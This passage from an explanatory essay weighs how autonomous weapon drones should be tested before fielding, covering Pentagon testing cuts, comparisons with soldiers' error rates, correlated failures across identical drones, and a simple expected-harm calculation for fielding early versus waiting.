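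Testing continues because the Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own test organisations, but the cuts leave fewer people outside those services who can question a test plan. For the drone, there might be nobody to ask why all the bad-weather flights in its assurance case took place without dust.

Meanwhile the Department wants to field autonomous weapons much faster. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should be partly operational by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise the command, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation passes. The near-term milestones in Vincent's account cover guidance to the forces, robotics careers, legal powers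 and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

### Do machines only have to match soldiers?

Armies don't test their soldiers exhaustively either. They may send an 18-year-old into combat after a few months of training, without knowing how that person will react to every mixture of dust, darkness and fear. Soldiers also attack the wrong vehicles, sometimes because they are exhausted or angry, which a machine can't be. On this view, requiring millions of trials holds the drone to a standard that no human could meet, and a drone that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers should be good enough.

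This argument is partly right because civilians near the target are safer with whichever attacker makes fewer mistakes, and a weapon doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. The guidebook's evaluation methods include human performance standards.

But short tests work for people because they add a little evidence to the great deal that examiners already know about people. Examiners have no comparable knowledge of the drone. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, but if the learner stops for a cyclist, the examiner can assume that the learner would also stop for a horse or for a woman pushing a bicycle. Nobody could safely have assumed this about the Uber car in Tempe. Sparrow and colleagues, the Institute for Defense Analyses team, similarly reply that people bring common sense to situations outside their training.

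Their second reply is that identical systems can all fail together. Suppose a column of 50 farm tractors with tarpaulins crosses the battlefield, and 50 crews each judge one tractor, with a 2% chance of mistaking it for a military vehicle. On average, the crews attack one tractor. Now suppose 50 identical drones replace the crews, with a 1% chance that the tarpaulins fool their software, in which case all 50 attack. The drones attack half a tractor on average, so they look twice as safe, but in the worst case they attack the whole column. Crews can also warn each other by radio after the first mistake.

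Soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours. Once a fault is found, identical software is also faster to correct, because engineers can update every drone overnight, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers in groups. Shared failures are therefore most dangerous before anyone notices them, which is a reason to limit how many drones fly at once.

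Testers could compare people and drones by showing both the same recordings. If soldiers misjudge 20 of 1,000 scenes and the drone misjudges ten, the drone is better on those scenes. But the comparison is biased towards the drone if testers chose scenes like its training data, because human common sense matters most in scenes that nobody thought to include. And if all ten of the drone's errors involve milk tankers, tanker drivers may be in more danger than before even though the total has fallen, and an enemy could learn to exploit the pattern.

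Matching human performance is therefore a reasonable minimum for approval, but evaluators also need to limit the damage from a shared failure and test the drone in unfamiliar conditions.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying approval can also do harm. Soldiers may die because they lack a weapon that would have protected them, and crews may keep using older weapons that make more mistakes. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

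Whether he is right about a particular weapon depends on how likely a serious hidden flaw is. Suppose an army flies 3,000 missions a year, and its present weapons hit a wrong object in one mission in 500, or six times a year. The drone would do so three times a year if it works as well as its tests suggest, but 60 times if it has a flaw that appears only in war. If p is the probability of such a flaw, the expected number of wrong attacks in the first year is:

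3 + 57p

Fielding the drone immediately causes fewer wrong attacks than waiting if p is below about 5%. If p is 20%, fielding it immediately would cause more than 14 on average, compared with six from waiting. The calculation leaves out the soldiers whom the drone might save, and counting them would raise the acceptable value of p. It also leaves out the possibility that commanders would withdraw a flawed drone before the year ended.

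Waiting also helps only if the army uses the time to learn something new. Another year of flights like the 2,995 in the assurance case would barely reduce p, but flights in a new region, or against soldiers trying to fool the drone, might reduce it a lot.

The best argument for early fielding is that real use shows what enemies actually do, which no test range can fully reproduce. If the army began with 300 missions and stopped to investigate after the first wrong attack, a drone with the serious flaw would make that attack after about 50 missions on average. It would have only about a 0.2% chance of completing all 300 without one. A sound drone would also make a wrong attack in 26% of such trials, so investigators would need the recordings to distinguish a flaw from bad luck.

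The plan works only if someone notices a mistaken attack and has the authority to ground the fleet. Noticing is hard when the only witnesses are on the enemy's side of the front. The people under the drone also bear much of the risk of the experiment without having agreed to it. Starting with search-and-report missions avoids most of this danger and still collects data from a real war, although the enemy may not react fully until the drone begins to attack.

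Cutting tests may also save less time than its supporters expect. GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version, up from ten years for a similar group in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems discovered in testing, but GAO says the tests usually reveal earlier mistakes, such as unrealistic assumptions about how the weapon would perform. It recommends involving testers from the start. For the drone, engineers could then still choose a different sensor when tests show that dust and a low sun blind the camera.
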